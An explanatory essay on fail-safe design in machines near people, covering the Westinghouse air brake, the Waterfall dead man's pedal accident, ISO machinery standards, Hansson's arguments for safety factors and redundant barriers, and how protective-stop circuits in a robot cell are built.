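# Fail-safe design, protective stops and fault reporting in machines that work near people

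## What does it mean for a machine to fail safely?

A machine fails safely when the breakdown of one of its parts leaves it in a condition that endangers nobody. Railway engineers were building brakes on this principle in the 1870s, and designers of lifts, presses, reactors and industrial robots now rely on it too. A machine that works near people may also have to stop when someone comes too close, even when all its parts are working, or report that something is wrong. A machine can have any of these three functions without the others, although they are easy to treat as one because they often share a control cabinet and some of the wiring.

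### A robot cell and its vocabulary

In a hypothetical factory cell, a robot arm picks metal castings from a pallet and loads them into a machine tool. A fence closes off three sides, and the fourth is open because a worker has to walk in several times a shift to change the pallet or clear a jam. A laser scanner near the floor monitors the opening, and there is a red button on a post beside it.

The basic vocabulary for such a cell comes from ISO 12100, a 2010 machinery standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Standards Malaysia's *Safety of machinery* (2012), a national adoption with identical text, defines harm as physical injury or damage to health and a hazard as a potential source of harm. The swinging arm is a hazard, and so is the casting in its gripper, which could fall. Risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be, so the same arm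 poses a high risk when a worker is in reach and very little in an empty, locked cell. The standard does not cover damage to property, so a batch of castings ruined by a stop does not count as harm.

A failure is an event, while a fault is a state. If a scanner's cable snaps, that is a failure, and the scanner then has a fault until someone repairs the cable. Faults can go unnoticed for months, because a worker who has had no reason to cross the beam cannot tell whether the scanner works.

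A safety function is a function whose failure would immediately raise the risk, such as stopping a robot arm when someone enters its cell. If a scanner detects the person and the control system halts the arm, that is a protective stop, which a safeguard triggers without a human decision. An emergency stop requires a person's deliberate action, usually pressing a red button, so it depends on someone seeing the danger and reaching the button in time. A worker already pinned by the arm may not be able to reach it. Both stops should bring the cell to a safe state, in which it poses no unacceptable danger to people. Engineers also categorize stops by whether and when the motors lose power.

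### Stopping, carrying on, or reporting

If the scanner's cable snaps in a fail-safe cell, the loss of signal itself stops the arm, and production halts until someone repairs the cable. In a fail-operational cell, a second scanner takes over and the arm keeps loading with its protection intact. In a third kind of cell, a lamp lights and the log records "scanner fault", but the arm keeps moving at full speed past an opening that nothing monitors.

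A fail-safe design gives up output to protect people. A fail-operational design, which keeps a function running after a fault, costs more because it usually needs duplicate parts. It is worth the cost when losing the function would itself be dangerous. For example, a gripper that holds a forty-kilogram casting above a worker must keep holding it after the air supply fails. A single machine can need both designs, with an arm that stops after a fault and a gripper that keeps its hold.

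A machine that only reports a fault has not failed safely. If the scanner guarding a robot arm fails and the arm keeps running, a warning lamp lowers the risk only if somebody sees it, understands it and acts before the next worker walks in. Until then the cell is at least as dangerous as one that never had a scanner, and arguably more dangerous, because the worker expects the arm to stop.

### The train brake

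George Westinghouse, an American inventor, patented his first air brake in 1869. It was not fail-safe, and its defects led to the design that followed. The U.S. Supreme Court's 1898 patent judgment in *Westinghouse v. Boyden Power Brake Co* describes how both versions worked.

In the first, the straight-air brake, a steam-driven pump filled a reservoir on the locomotive with air at about eighty pounds per square inch. A pipe ran from the reservoir through the cab and back under every car, with flexible hoses between the cars. To brake, the driver opened a valve, and air flowed down the pipe into a cylinder on each car, where a piston worked the levers that pressed the brake shoes to the wheels. When he let the air out, springs pushed the pistons back.

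The air took about a second to travel the length of each car, so a fifty-car train at fifty miles an hour would run half a mile before its last car began to brake. A broken coupling was worse, because the hoses pulled apart and the air escaped. Any brakes already on then released, and the driver could not brake the detached cars at all.

Westinghouse's answer was to store air on each car. His patent of March 1872, *Improvement in steam-power air-brakes and signals*, still relied on a mechanism to detect the accident: a stem under the car that would strike the ground if the wheels left the rails, and a cord or chain that would pull tight if a coupling broke. Either one turned a cock, which let the stored air into the brake cylinder. The arrangement worked only as long as the stem, the chain and the cock were themselves in order. The triple valve, which first appeared in a patent of 1873, removed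 the need for a detector. In its developed form the brake worked like this:

1. Before the train leaves, air from the locomotive fills the pipe and, through a triple valve on each car, a reservoir under that car. With equal pressure on both sides of the valve's piston, the brakes stay off.
2. To brake, the driver lets air out of the pipe.
3. The pressure in each car's reservoir is now higher than the pressure in the pipe. The difference moves the valve, which closes the passage back to the pipe and opens one from the reservoir to the brake cylinder.
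4. The stored air drives the brake piston, and the shoes grip the wheels.
5. To release, the driver refills the pipe. The valve moves back, the reservoir recharges, and the air in the brake cylinder escapes.

If the train breaks in two, air escapes through the parted hoses and steps 3 and 4 follow automatically. The first brake needed an intact pipe to stop the train, because pressure in the pipe applied the brakes. In the second, as the court in *Westinghouse Air Brake Co. v. New York Air Brake Co* explained, the system stood at working pressure to keep the brakes from applying, so the train can't run unless the pipe is intact.

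According to *Westinghouse Automatic Air Brake*, a page by the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), railways in the United States and around the world have adopted the triple valve almost universally. An ASME brochure says that engineers considered the system fail-safe because any failure in the train line caused a loss of pressure. That is slightly overstated. The brake is fail-safe against leaks, ruptures and broken couplings, but not against every failure. Each car's pipe had a stop-cock near either end, and one left closed in mid-train would trap the pressure behind it, so the rear cars would stay unbraked however much air the driver let out. A reservoir that had leaked empty could not apply the brakes either. Any claim that a machine is fail-safe covers only certain failures, even if nobody has listed them.

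### The dead man's handle

The same reversal can protect against the failure of a person. Electric trains, which arrived at the end of the nineteenth century, needed no fireman, so the driver was alone in the cab and nobody there could take over if he fell ill. How It Works' *What is the dead man's handle?* describes the original remedy, a flat knob on top of the controller handle, resting on a spring so weak that the driver's hand held it down without effort. The controller worked normally while the knob stayed down, but if the driver's hand lifted for any reason, the current cut out and the brakes came on.

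*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006), a philosophical essay, sorts the principles of safe engineering into four families. It groups the dead man's handle with the safety valve of a steam boiler. Both make a process shut itself down when a device fails or its operator loses control.

The dead man's handle has a weakness that the brake lacks, because it can detect only whether something is pressing on it, not whether the driver is conscious. On 31 January 2003, a passenger train from Sydney to Port Kembla overturned near Waterfall, New South Wales, after entering a curve with a 60 km/h limit at about 117 km/h. The driver and six passengers died. NSW State Archives' *Special Commission of Inquiry into the Waterfall Rail Accident* records the commission's finding that the driver had a sudden cardiac arrest and that the weight of his legs then kept the dead man's pedal in its set position.

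The pedal was designed more carefully than the old knob. The driver had to hold it in a central position, and either too much or too little pressure would trigger the brakes. NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* reports that the device on the wrecked train passed its tests after the accident. But setting the pedal took 84 to 96 newtons of force, and it then stayed set until the force fell to between 39 and 54 newtons. In simulator trials with volunteers of the driver's build, a person weighing more than 110 kg with both feet well forward held it down by leg weight alone. The driver weighed about 118 kg. A training instructor had reported the problem in November 1988, over fourteen years before the accident.

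One remedy is a vigilance control, which periodically requires a new action from the driver and applies the brakes if none comes. A study for the commission concluded that such a system would have prevented the accident, but the ministry's investigators declined to call it a complete substitute for the dead man's device, because on some stretches a train could reach overturning speed before the shortest warning cycle ended.

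### Why a warning comes last

Even a good stop is a second-best measure under ISO 12100, which ranks the designer's options in a fixed order. The first is inherently safe design, which removes a hazard or reduces the risk through the features of the machine itself. The second is safeguarding with guards and protective devices, together with complementary measures such as the emergency stop. The third is information for use, provided through signals, markings, written warnings and the instruction handbook.

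In the robot cell, the designer would first ask whether the worker needs to enter at all. A conveyor could bring the pallets out to the fence, and the points that need adjustment could sit outside the arm's reach. A lighter or slower arm would do less damage to anyone it struck. The fence and the scanner protect people from the remaining danger, and a sign at the opening warns them of the risk that these measures don't remove.

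The measures are ranked in this order because some are more likely than others to keep working in real use. ISO (2003), an earlier edition whose content the 2010 text kept without technical change, states that measures built into the machine are likely to remain effective, whereas even well-designed safeguards may fail or people may violate them, and users may not follow information. If a hazard has been removed, there is no safeguard against it to maintain. Hansson finds the same preference across engineering. For instance, fireproof materials rank above flammable ones that someone has to keep cool.

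A warning sign does not change how fast or how far the machine's arm moves, so it protects people only if they notice it, understand it and obey it on every visit. That includes people who have never seen the cell before and regular visitors who no longer notice the sign. The Waterfall train shows how weak this kind of protection can be. Its operator counted the guard, who rode at the far end, as a second defence if the driver collapsed. NSW Ministry of Transport found that guards' training did not cover recognising a speeding train and stopping it, and on the day of the accident the guard did not intervene.

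Information is still necessary, because some risk remains in almost any useful machine and people cannot allow for a danger they have not heard of. The draft revision of ISO 12100 that ISO has circulated keeps the three steps.

ISO 12100 is at the top of a hierarchy of machine safety standards. According to Standards Malaysia's text, type-A standards such as this one give general principles, type-B standards deal with one safety aspect or one kind of safeguard across many machines, and type-C standards cover a particular machine. Where they conflict, the type-C standard takes precedence. The robot standard, ISO 10218, is type C. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, note that part 1 of its 2025 edition, which covers the robot itself, relies on ISO 12100 for the whole method of risk assessment. These standards are not themselves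 law. Standards Malaysia describes its own as voluntary unless a regulator makes them mandatory, and warns that compliance gives no immunity from legal obligations. In Europe, a manufacturer who follows a "harmonised" standard can presume that the machine meets the legal requirements which that standard covers. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 had this status, but Hartmann and colleagues describe the 2025 edition as an international document without mandatory regional endorsement.

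### Which state is the safe one?

All of this assumes that the designer knows which condition is safe. For the train, it was standing still with the brakes on. A boiler under too much pressure has to release steam, so a valve that fails shut is dangerous. A reactor has to shut down, and it still needs cooling afterwards.

A robot arm is harder to make fail safely than a train. If its motors lose power and nothing holds it up, gravity pulls the arm down, perhaps onto the worker the stop was meant to protect. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 robot standard adds a requirement to keep the arm in a safe position when the power fails, and explicitly addresses gravity and stored energy. Brakes on the joints can do this for an arm bolted to the floor, but not for a two-legged robot, which falls over when it stops balancing.

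Whether a machine fails safely depends on where people are as well as on the machinery. If the air supply fails while a gripper is holding a casting overhead, a spring that keeps the gripper closed stops the casting from falling. But if the gripper has just closed on someone's hand, the same spring traps the hand. Similarly, a stopped arm is harmless to a worker two metres away, but it can keep a worker pinned against the machine tool, so the cell should have a way to move the arm without its motors.

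## Why guard against failures that cannot be given a probability?

The designer of the robot cell can look up how often a given model of scanner breaks down, but not how often a worker will step around the scanner to save time, or how likely it is that a coolant the factory buys next year will soften the gripper's rubber pads. Engineers protect people against such events anyway, often by making things stronger than necessary or adding a second safeguard. In his 2006 essay *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that these practices are indispensable because they work even when nobody can supply a probability.

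### Two lists of principles

Hansson identifies four practices that many fields of engineering share: inherently safe design, self-shutdown (which he calls "negative feedback"), safety factors, and multiple independent barriers. The first two were covered earlier. Safety factors make a structure stronger than its expected load requires. Multiple independent barriers are arranged in sequence, so that if one fails the next is still intact. The early barriers prevent accidents, later ones limit the damage, and rescue services come last.

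Two years later, Möller and Hansson (2008), in *Principles of engineering safety*, collected 24 principles from the safety literature and sorted them into inherently safe design, safety reserves, safe fail and procedural safeguards. The two lists overlap without matching:

| 2006 list | 2008 list | Example in the robot cell |
|---|---|---|
| Inherently safe design | Inherently safe design | A weaker motor and rounded edges limit the harm from a collision |
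| Safety factors | Safety reserves | The gripper can hold twice the weight of the heaviest casting |
| Negative feedback | Safe fail | The arm stops if the scanner's signal disappears |
| Multiple independent barriers | No heading of its own | A fence, a scanner and a low-powered arm back each other up |
| Outside the four | Procedural safeguards | The worker locks the power off before clearing a jam |

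Safe fail is broader than negative feedback. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (2016), which uses the 2008 headings, describes safe fail as a system remaining safe when it fails in its intended operation. A spring that keeps the gripper closed after the air supply fails would count, although it shuts nothing down. Independent barriers could also fit under safe fail, since the second keeps people safe when the first breaks. The main addition in 2008 was procedural safeguards. In 2006 Hansson had called training, maintenance and incident reporting important practices, but did not include them in his four principles.

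These families differ in how much the designer has to foresee. The weaker motor limits the force of a collision whether the cause is a software bug, a broken sensor or a worker's mistake. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) also uses this example. A scanner helps only if the danger begins with someone crossing its field. Hendershot (2004), in *Inherently Safer Design*, calls removing or reducing hazards the most robust approach, but adds that most facilities also need passive, active and procedural protection. In the cell, the fence is passive because it works just by standing there. The scanner is active because it has to detect a person, send a signal and get the arm to stop. The lock on the power switch is procedural because it works only if the worker uses it.

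### Risk and uncertainty

Decision theorists use the word "risk" more narrowly than machine-safety engineers do. To them, a person decides under risk when she knows the probabilities of the possible outcomes, as in Hansson's example of a bet at the roulette table. She decides under uncertainty when she does not know the probabilities, knows them too imprecisely, or cannot even list the outcomes, as in his example of a choice between two dinner parties.

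Very few real decisions have known probabilities, as roulette does. A scanner's failure rate comes from scanners in other factories, which may be cleaner and cooler, so someone has to judge whether it holds in this one. An engineer who treats the rate as known chooses to simplify the problem. There may be no usable figure for how people will behave around a new machine. Hansson cites drivers who drove faster or braked later when their cars had better brakes. He says there may also be no usable figure for unexpected failures in new materials and complex new software, and nobody can rule out a type of failure that no one has thought of.

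Reducing uncertainty helps with practical choices as well as research. Suppose one gripper drops between one and two castings per million cycles, and a newer model drops somewhere between 0.1 and 50. The newer one may turn out to be better, but a designer who picks the older one knows she is accepting at most two drops per million cycles.

The Swedish plan for burying nuclear waste uses several barriers to guard against uncertainty. As Hansson describes it, the waste goes into a copper canister, inside a layer of bentonite clay, deep in rock that would slow any leak on its way to the surface. If one barrier fails, the remaining ones should suffice. By the usual standards of probabilistic risk analysis (PRA), which estimates the probability and consequences of possible accidents, not all of these barriers would be necessary. But the canister might fail for a reason nobody included in the calculation,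 and the clay could still hold back the leak.

### What a safety factor allows for

People have probably always built things a little stronger than necessary, but numerical safety factors seem to date from the second half of the nineteenth century. In the 1860s, the German railway engineer August Wöhler recommended a factor of 2 for tension. A safety factor is usually the greatest load a part can bear without failing in a particular way, divided by the load it will carry. A part can have one factor for bending permanently and another for fatigue, the damage that repeated loading causes. A safety margin serves the same purpose, but it is an amount added instead of a ratio. The minimum distance between aircraft is an example.

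The gripper in the cell has to hold a forty-kilogram casting, which weighs about 390 newtons. With a safety factor of 2, it can hold about 780. Hansson lists five sources of failure that the extra strength should cover, and each could arise here:

1. **Higher loads than foreseen.** If the arm brakes at 5 metres per second squared while lowering the casting, the load rises to about 590 newtons, which uses up half the reserve.
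2. **Worse material than foreseen.** One batch of steel for the gripper's fingers is weaker than the supplier's certificate promises.
3. **Imperfect theory of a known failure mechanism.** The designer's formula for fatigue assumes smooth, regular loading, but the fingers also take knocks from the machine tool.
4. **Unknown failure mechanisms.** The new coolant attacks the rubber pads in a way that nobody has seen before.
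5. **Human error.** Someone types 40 into a field that expects pounds, and so designs the gripper for an eighteen-kilogram casting. That is an error of 2.2 times, slightly more than a factor of 2 can absorb.

With enough measurements, an engineer can describe the variation in loads and materials as a probability distribution. But faulty theory, unknown mechanisms and human error make the calculation or its assumptions wrong, and Hansson finds it hard to see how anyone could adjust a calculation for the possibility that it is wrong. Extra strength helps in all five cases, as long as it is larger than the error.

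### Where the data run out

Probabilities can be unreliable even for something as measurable as the strength of steel. Hansson points out that one often cannot tell from test data which of several standard curves is right, a problem known as distribution arbitrariness. The curves nearly coincide in the middle but differ greatly in the tails, which include the rare, very weak parts.

Suppose gripper fingers have a mean strength of 100 units, with a standard deviation of 10, and the load on them is 60. Their strength might follow a normal distribution, which is a symmetrical bell curve, or a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the strength follows a bell curve.

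Under the normal distribution, a strength of 60 is 4 standard deviations below the mean, since (60 − 100) / 10 = −4. Under the lognormal, the logarithm of strength has a variance of ln(1 + 0.1²) = 0.00995, a standard deviation of about 0.0998 and a mean of ln 100 − 0.00995/2 = 4.600. The logarithm of 60 is 4.094, which is about 5.07 standard deviations below that mean.

| Chance that a finger's strength is below | Normal | Lognormal | Ratio |
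|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15.9% | 15.7% | 1.0 |
| 80 | 2.3% | 1.4% | 1.6 |
| 70 | 0.135% | 0.021% | 6.4 |
| 60 | 0.0032% | 0.00002% | 160 |

A manufacturer who breaks fifty fingers in a test should find about eight weaker than 90, whichever curve is right. But the chance of a finger weaker than 60 is about 3 in 100,000 under the normal curve and about 2 in 10 million under the lognormal, which is roughly 160 times smaller. To find one that weak, the manufacturer would have to break, on average, more than 30,000 fingers under the normal curve and about 5 million under the lognormal. A few hundred tests might show which curve fits better near the middle, but that is poor evidence about strengths the tests never reached.

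Choosing the normal curve is not always the cautious option, either. It gives low strengths a higher probability than the lognormal curve does, but loads are dangerous when they are high. For a load with the same mean and standard deviation, a value above 140 is about ten times as likely under the lognormal curve as under the normal curve.

With a larger safety factor, the designer does not have to choose between the curves. At a load of 60, the factor is 100/60, or about 1.7. If the designer limits the load to 40, the factor rises to 2.5, and the chance that a finger is too weak to hold the load is about 1 in a billion under the normal curve and far smaller under the lognormal. The two estimates now differ by an even larger ratio, but no sensible decision depends on which is right. The drawback is that the gripper is stronger than it needs to be almost all the time.

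### The ship without lifeboats

The Titanic's hull had sixteen supposedly watertight compartments, and the ship could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People therefore believed it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson argues that improving an early barrier, such as the hull, does not justify weakening a later one, such as the lifeboats.

Hansson then considers a harder case, in which a shipbuilder presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A PRA puts the chance of sinking incredibly low, and an economic analysis shows that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved. The same money could save many more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still keep the lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong, and an error could lead to disaster.

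An invented example shows how much depends on that possibility. Suppose the lifeboats cost 10 million dollars and would save 1,000 people if the ship sank, and the PRA puts the chance of sinking at 1 in 100,000 over the ship's life. The lifeboats then save 0.01 lives on average, at a cost of 1 billion dollars per life. But suppose there is also a 1 in 100 chance that the PRA contains a serious mistake, and that if it does, the ship has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking. This adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of sinking, ten times the original figure, and the cost per life falls to about 91 million dollars. If the chance of a serious mistake is 1 in 10, the cost per life falls to about 10 million dollars.

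Almost everything now depends on how likely the PRA is to be wrong, and the PRA cannot supply that number.

### Money, complexity and complacency

Hansson's argument sets no obvious limit on how many safeguards to add. If a possible error justifies lifeboats, it might also justify a second set of lifeboats and an escort ship. The case for the second set is weaker because it would add much less than the first. But Hansson gives no formula for when to stop and leaves that to the engineer's judgment.

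Many industries follow the ALARP rule, under which they reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable" and skip a measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. *Contributions to risk management*, a University of Stavanger thesis, reports that analysts mostly apply the rule to one measure at a time. As a result, they can miss side effects that cancel part of the benefit, and may give too much or too little weight to caution. In the robot cell, a third scanner could easily pass the test on its own, although the same money might have gone towards a conveyor that spares the worker from going in.

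Extra barriers also add parts, and parts can interact in ways that nobody planned. In the MIT lecture notes *Basic Design for Safety Principles*, Leveson (2006) recommends keeping parts, modes and interfaces to a minimum, and warns that dangerous complexity is easy to create with computers. A technician who finds the arm stopped may have to work out which of five devices stopped it. The barriers also may not be independent. If two scanners share a power supply, one blown fuse disables both, so multiplying their separate failure probabilities overestimates the protection.

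Complacency is harder to deal with. The drivers with better brakes used up some of their added safety by driving faster, and the Titanic had too few lifeboats because people trusted its hull. Organisations also become complacent over time. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recounts the conclusion of system safety pioneer Jens Rasmussen that defences tend to degenerate, especially when pressure to cut costs dominates. At Waterfall, the railway's second barrier was a guard who was expected to stop the train, but he was untrained, so the barrier gave little protection in practice.

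Rasmussen also thought this drift was predictable and could therefore be managed, provided somebody has the job of watching for it. The objection applies to PRA too, because an analyst who assumes each barrier is fully effective will miss the same decay. Inherently safe design avoids most of these problems. A weaker motor adds no parts and no separate device that people could neglect, though the cell may produce less.

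### Can probability cover the uncertainty?

Defenders of probabilistic methods have a good case against safety factors. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper in the library of the American Society of Civil Engineers, argues that strength and load both vary, so their ratio varies too, and a single value of it gives little information. It concludes that the probability of failure should replace the conventional idea of safety. For example, two parts with a mean strength of 100 and a fixed load of 50 both have a safety factor of 2, but they may not be equally safe. If strength follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 10, about 3 parts in 10 million are too weak. If the standard deviation is 25, more than 2 in 100 are.

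Followers of Bayesian decision theory go further. According to Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, their ideal is to give every statement about the world a definite probability, which leaves no uncertainty for safety factors to handle. The engineer includes her own estimate of the probability that the PRA is wrong, as in the lifeboat calculations above. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, accepts that the Bayesian approach should in principle handle all the uncertainties involved, but notes that present practice still uses other concepts, such as robustness design.

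Nobody can keep every open question in mind, and *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* presents reducing doubt to probabilities, or even to plain beliefs, as a way to make decisions manageable. But the numbers can look more reliable than they are. In a spreadsheet, a 1 in 100 chance that the analysis is wrong looks the same as a 1 in 100 chance that a scanner fails, even if the first is a guess and the second comes from thousands of scanners. A probability for "something we haven't thought of" also gives the designer little idea of what to build.

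A more modest defence of safety factors is that they don't need to measure safety. In *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, Clausen and Cantwell regard them as methods for reaching decisions from incomplete data, not as criteria for what makes a decision right. They suggest that people use the rules because the rules are simple to apply and because the people deciding can't or won't wait. On this view, the two parts with different standard deviations show that a safety factor is a crude tool, but not that an engineer without good data has a better one.

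Specialists disagree even about how to define safety. The ILO Encyclopaedia (2011) defines a system's level of safety by the probability of unwanted events over a given period. Havtil, a Norwegian safety regulator, considers probability times consequences too narrow a description of risk, and defines risk as the consequences of an activity together with the associated uncertainty.

Designers have been able to combine probabilities with safety factors for decades. *Safety Factors and Probability in Structural Design* (1969) combined an allowable risk with an "uncertainty factor" for incomplete information and imperfect knowledge. Doorn and Hansson (2011), in *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, also treat the two approaches as complementary. They consider PRA particularly useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of safety measures, and safety factors indispensable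 against dangers that have no meaningful probability. In the cell, the designer could use calculated failure rates to choose between two stop circuits, but would still give the gripper reserve strength for what the calculations leave out.

The remaining, narrower disagreement is over whether a very low calculated probability can ever justify removing the last barrier. A Bayesian who takes the possibility of error seriously will often buy the lifeboats too, but she would leave them out if she became confident enough in the analysis. Hansson distrusts that confidence. His argument is strongest when the barrier is cheap and the possible loss is enormous. It gives much less reason to install a third scanner in a cell with a slow, weak arm.

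### When principles conflict

A designer can accept all of these principles and still not know what to do when they conflict. *Handbook of Safety Principles* (Möller, Hansson and colleagues, 2018) covers a wide range of them, from defence in depth to cost-benefit analysis, and its introduction describes the field as rather confused. What the chemical industry calls "inherent safety" is close to what the nuclear industry calls "passive safety", and principles come in and out of fashion.

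Safety principles can conflict with one another. An expensive reduction of an already low radiation dose fails a cost-benefit test, but on some readings the rule of keeping doses "as low as reasonably achievable" requires it. Adding a barrier can conflict with the principle of simplicity, because the extra barrier may make a system harder to manage in an emergency. A single principle can also conflict with itself. The substitution principle favours less flammable and less toxic substances, so it does not settle the choice between a fluid that burns less easily and another that is less poisonous.

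The gripper in the robot cell involves a conflict of this kind. Doubling its strength protects the worker from a falling casting but probably makes the gripper heavier, and a heavier gripper hits a person with more energy at the same speed. The designer could slow the arm to compensate, which would reduce output somewhat. Using a stronger, lighter material instead would reduce the risk from the added weight but introduce more uncertainty, because the material's long-term behaviour is less well known.

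Experience does not yet clearly show which principles deserve priority. The *Handbook of Safety Principles* describes a literature that relies too much on advocacy and too little on evidence, and says researchers still need to find out what effects, if any, the principles have on safety outcomes.

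## How is a stop built so that a broken part triggers it?

When a worker walks into the robot cell, the scanner detects her, a control unit processes its signal, the drives stop the motors, and the brakes hold the arm. A fault in any of these parts could leave the arm moving. Designers handle many such faults the way Westinghouse handled the broken coupling, by letting the arm run only while a signal is present, so that losing the signal stops it. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) calls this the de-energisation principle, and engineers also call such circuits energise-to-run. The guide, published by the German Social Accident Insurance, explains the 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, the main standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. ISO issued a newer edition in 2023.

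The principle covers cut wires and failed power supplies, but not faults that keep the signal on, such as a welded contact or a frozen processor. The designer needs a second way to stop the arm when those faults occur, and a test that detects the first fault before the second way fails too.

### From the scanner to the control unit

The scanner has two outputs, each with its own wire to the control unit. It keeps both at 24 volts while the opening is clear and drops both to zero when someone enters. A cut wire also carries zero volts, so the arm stops. If a forklift crushes the cable and one wire touches the 24-volt supply, that wire stays at 24 volts whatever the scanner does. The other wire still works, so the arm still stops for a worker, but the cell no longer has a backup and shows no outward sign of the fault.

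Test pulses reveal this fault. The scanner regularly switches each output off for a fraction of a millisecond, too briefly for the control unit to treat it as a stop, and measures the voltage on the wire. If the voltage does not drop, something else is feeding the wire. The scanner pulses the two outputs at different moments, so if both voltages drop together, the wires are touching. In either case, the scanner switches both outputs off and the arm stops.

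The optics need a test as well. A scanner with a failed laser gets no echo from a worker, so it can't distinguish the worker from an empty floor. Manufacturers can test for this by putting a reference target inside the housing that the beam has to hit on every rotation.

### Contacts that weld

In a simple cell, the control unit may be a pair of relays. A relay is a switch that an electromagnet holds closed against a spring. When the scanner's signal disappears, the magnet loses its current and the spring opens the contacts. But a surge of current can weld the contacts together, and the spring may be too weak to separate them. The designer therefore connects the two relays in series, so that either can break the circuit.

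If a contact in one relay welds shut, the other relay still stops the arm, and the cell seems to work normally until the second relay welds too. Relays with forcibly guided contacts make the first weld detectable. A rigid link inside each relay prevents its working contact and monitoring contact from both being closed, so if the working contact welds shut, the monitoring contact cannot close. The designer wires the monitoring contacts of both relays into the start circuit, so after the first weld the arm stops as usual but cannot start again.

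Hauke and colleagues note that a relay's failure to switch off typically shows up only when something triggers the stop. In a cell that people rarely enter, that may not happen for a long time, so someone has to schedule a test.

The air valve on the gripper has a similar weakness. If it stays in one position for a long time, its seals can swell or its lubricating film can break down, which makes it harder to move. Hauke and colleagues recommend using a return spring with plenty of force to spare and switching the valve regularly, for example at intervals of less than eight hours.

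### Processors that freeze

Many cells use a programmable safety controller instead of relays. If its processor freezes with the output on, the arm can keep moving even after someone walks in. A watchdog timer guards against this. The program has to send the timer a pulse every few milliseconds, and if a pulse does not arrive, the timer cuts the output.

The watchdog must not depend on the processor it monitors. For a single channel with automatic tests, Hauke and colleagues reject a watchdog on the same chip as the processor unless the chip has special internal separation. They also reject a test that exists only as software and relies on that software to cut the power. In both designs, one fault could disable both the program and the check on it.

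A processor can also keep running but produce wrong results, for example because of a faulty memory cell. The pulses still arrive on time, so the watchdog does nothing. A common remedy is to have two processors evaluate the same inputs and compare results. Either can stop the arm if the results disagree. Running the program twice on one processor is generally not enough, because a hardware fault can affect both runs.

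### Taking power from the motors

The drive is the electronic unit that powers a motor, switching power transistors on and off in a precise sequence to make it turn. A function called safe torque off (STO) blocks the switching signals, usually through two separate paths. A short-circuited transistor cannot reproduce the sequence, so a damaged drive might jerk the motor through part of a turn but could not keep it turning. STO leaves the drive connected to the mains, so an electrician still has to isolate it before touching the wiring.

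The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines three stop categories in IEC 60204-1, its standard for the electrical equipment of machines. Hauke and colleagues match them to functions of the drive:

| Stop category | What happens to the arm | Drive function |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses motor power at once | Safe torque off (STO) |
| 1 | The motors slow it down, then lose power | Safe stop 1 (SS1) |
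| 2 | The motors slow it down and stay powered to hold it still | Safe stop 2 (SS2) |

Category 0 relies on the fewest working parts, but a fast arm may leave its planned path, and the mechanical brakes have to absorb all of its energy. Category 1 is gentler, but it needs a working drive during the slowdown. One version of SS1 monitors the deceleration and can trigger STO early if the speed is wrong. Another cuts the power after a fixed time, so if a fault makes the arm speed up instead of slowing down, the arm can keep accelerating until that time runs out.

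A category 2 stop lets the arm resume quickly after a pallet change. Because the motors still have power, the drive has to monitor the arm and cut the power if it creeps. Hauke and colleagues list STO, SS1 and SS2 as possible responses to a safeguard such as the scanner, but only STO and SS1 for the emergency stop.

### Holding the arm up

An arm can still fall when its motors lose power. Springs therefore press the joint brakes closed and an electric current holds them open, so a cut wire or a power failure applies the brakes. Designers can normally leave motors out of the safety calculation, because a motor without power does no harm. Hauke and colleagues make an exception for vertical axes, where gravity still acts on the machine after power is lost. For these axes, the calculation also includes the parts that hold the axis in place, and the machine may need an additional mechanical brake.

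A brake takes time to close. If it takes a tenth of a second and the motor loses power just as the brake starts to close, a freely falling arm would drop about 5 centimetres before the brake gripped. Friction and gearing reduce the drop, and a category 1 stop can prevent it by keeping the motor powered until the brake has closed.

A worn or oily brake is harder to detect than a cut wire, because the spring still closes it and it slips only under load. The controller can test for this by closing the brake, driving the motor against it with a set torque, and checking that the joint stays still.

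### Starting again

If the worker walks past the scanner's field and further into the cell, the opening is clear again. An arm that restarted on that basis alone would start with her inside. The control unit therefore keeps the arm stopped until someone presses a reset button, which Hauke and colleagues describe as an acknowledgement that people have left the area behind the safeguard. The button belongs outside the cell, out of reach from inside, where the whole interior is visible. Pressing it only allows the arm to run again, and a separate start command sets the arm moving.

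If the reset button's contact welds shut, or somebody tapes the button down, a simple circuit will reset itself after every stop. A better circuit resets only after the button's signal comes on and goes off again. But no circuit can detect whether the person pressing the button has looked behind the machine tool, where a colleague may be kneeling.

### How reliable does a stop have to be?

Even a stop with all these features can fail, so engineers set limits on how often it may do so. ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels (PL), each covering a range of average probability of dangerous failure per hour. A failure is dangerous if it prevents the safety function from working, so a cut wire that halts production is a safe failure.

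| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These are years of continuous operation. The designer first works out which level the risk requires, based on how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid the harm. She then calculates which level her design reaches.

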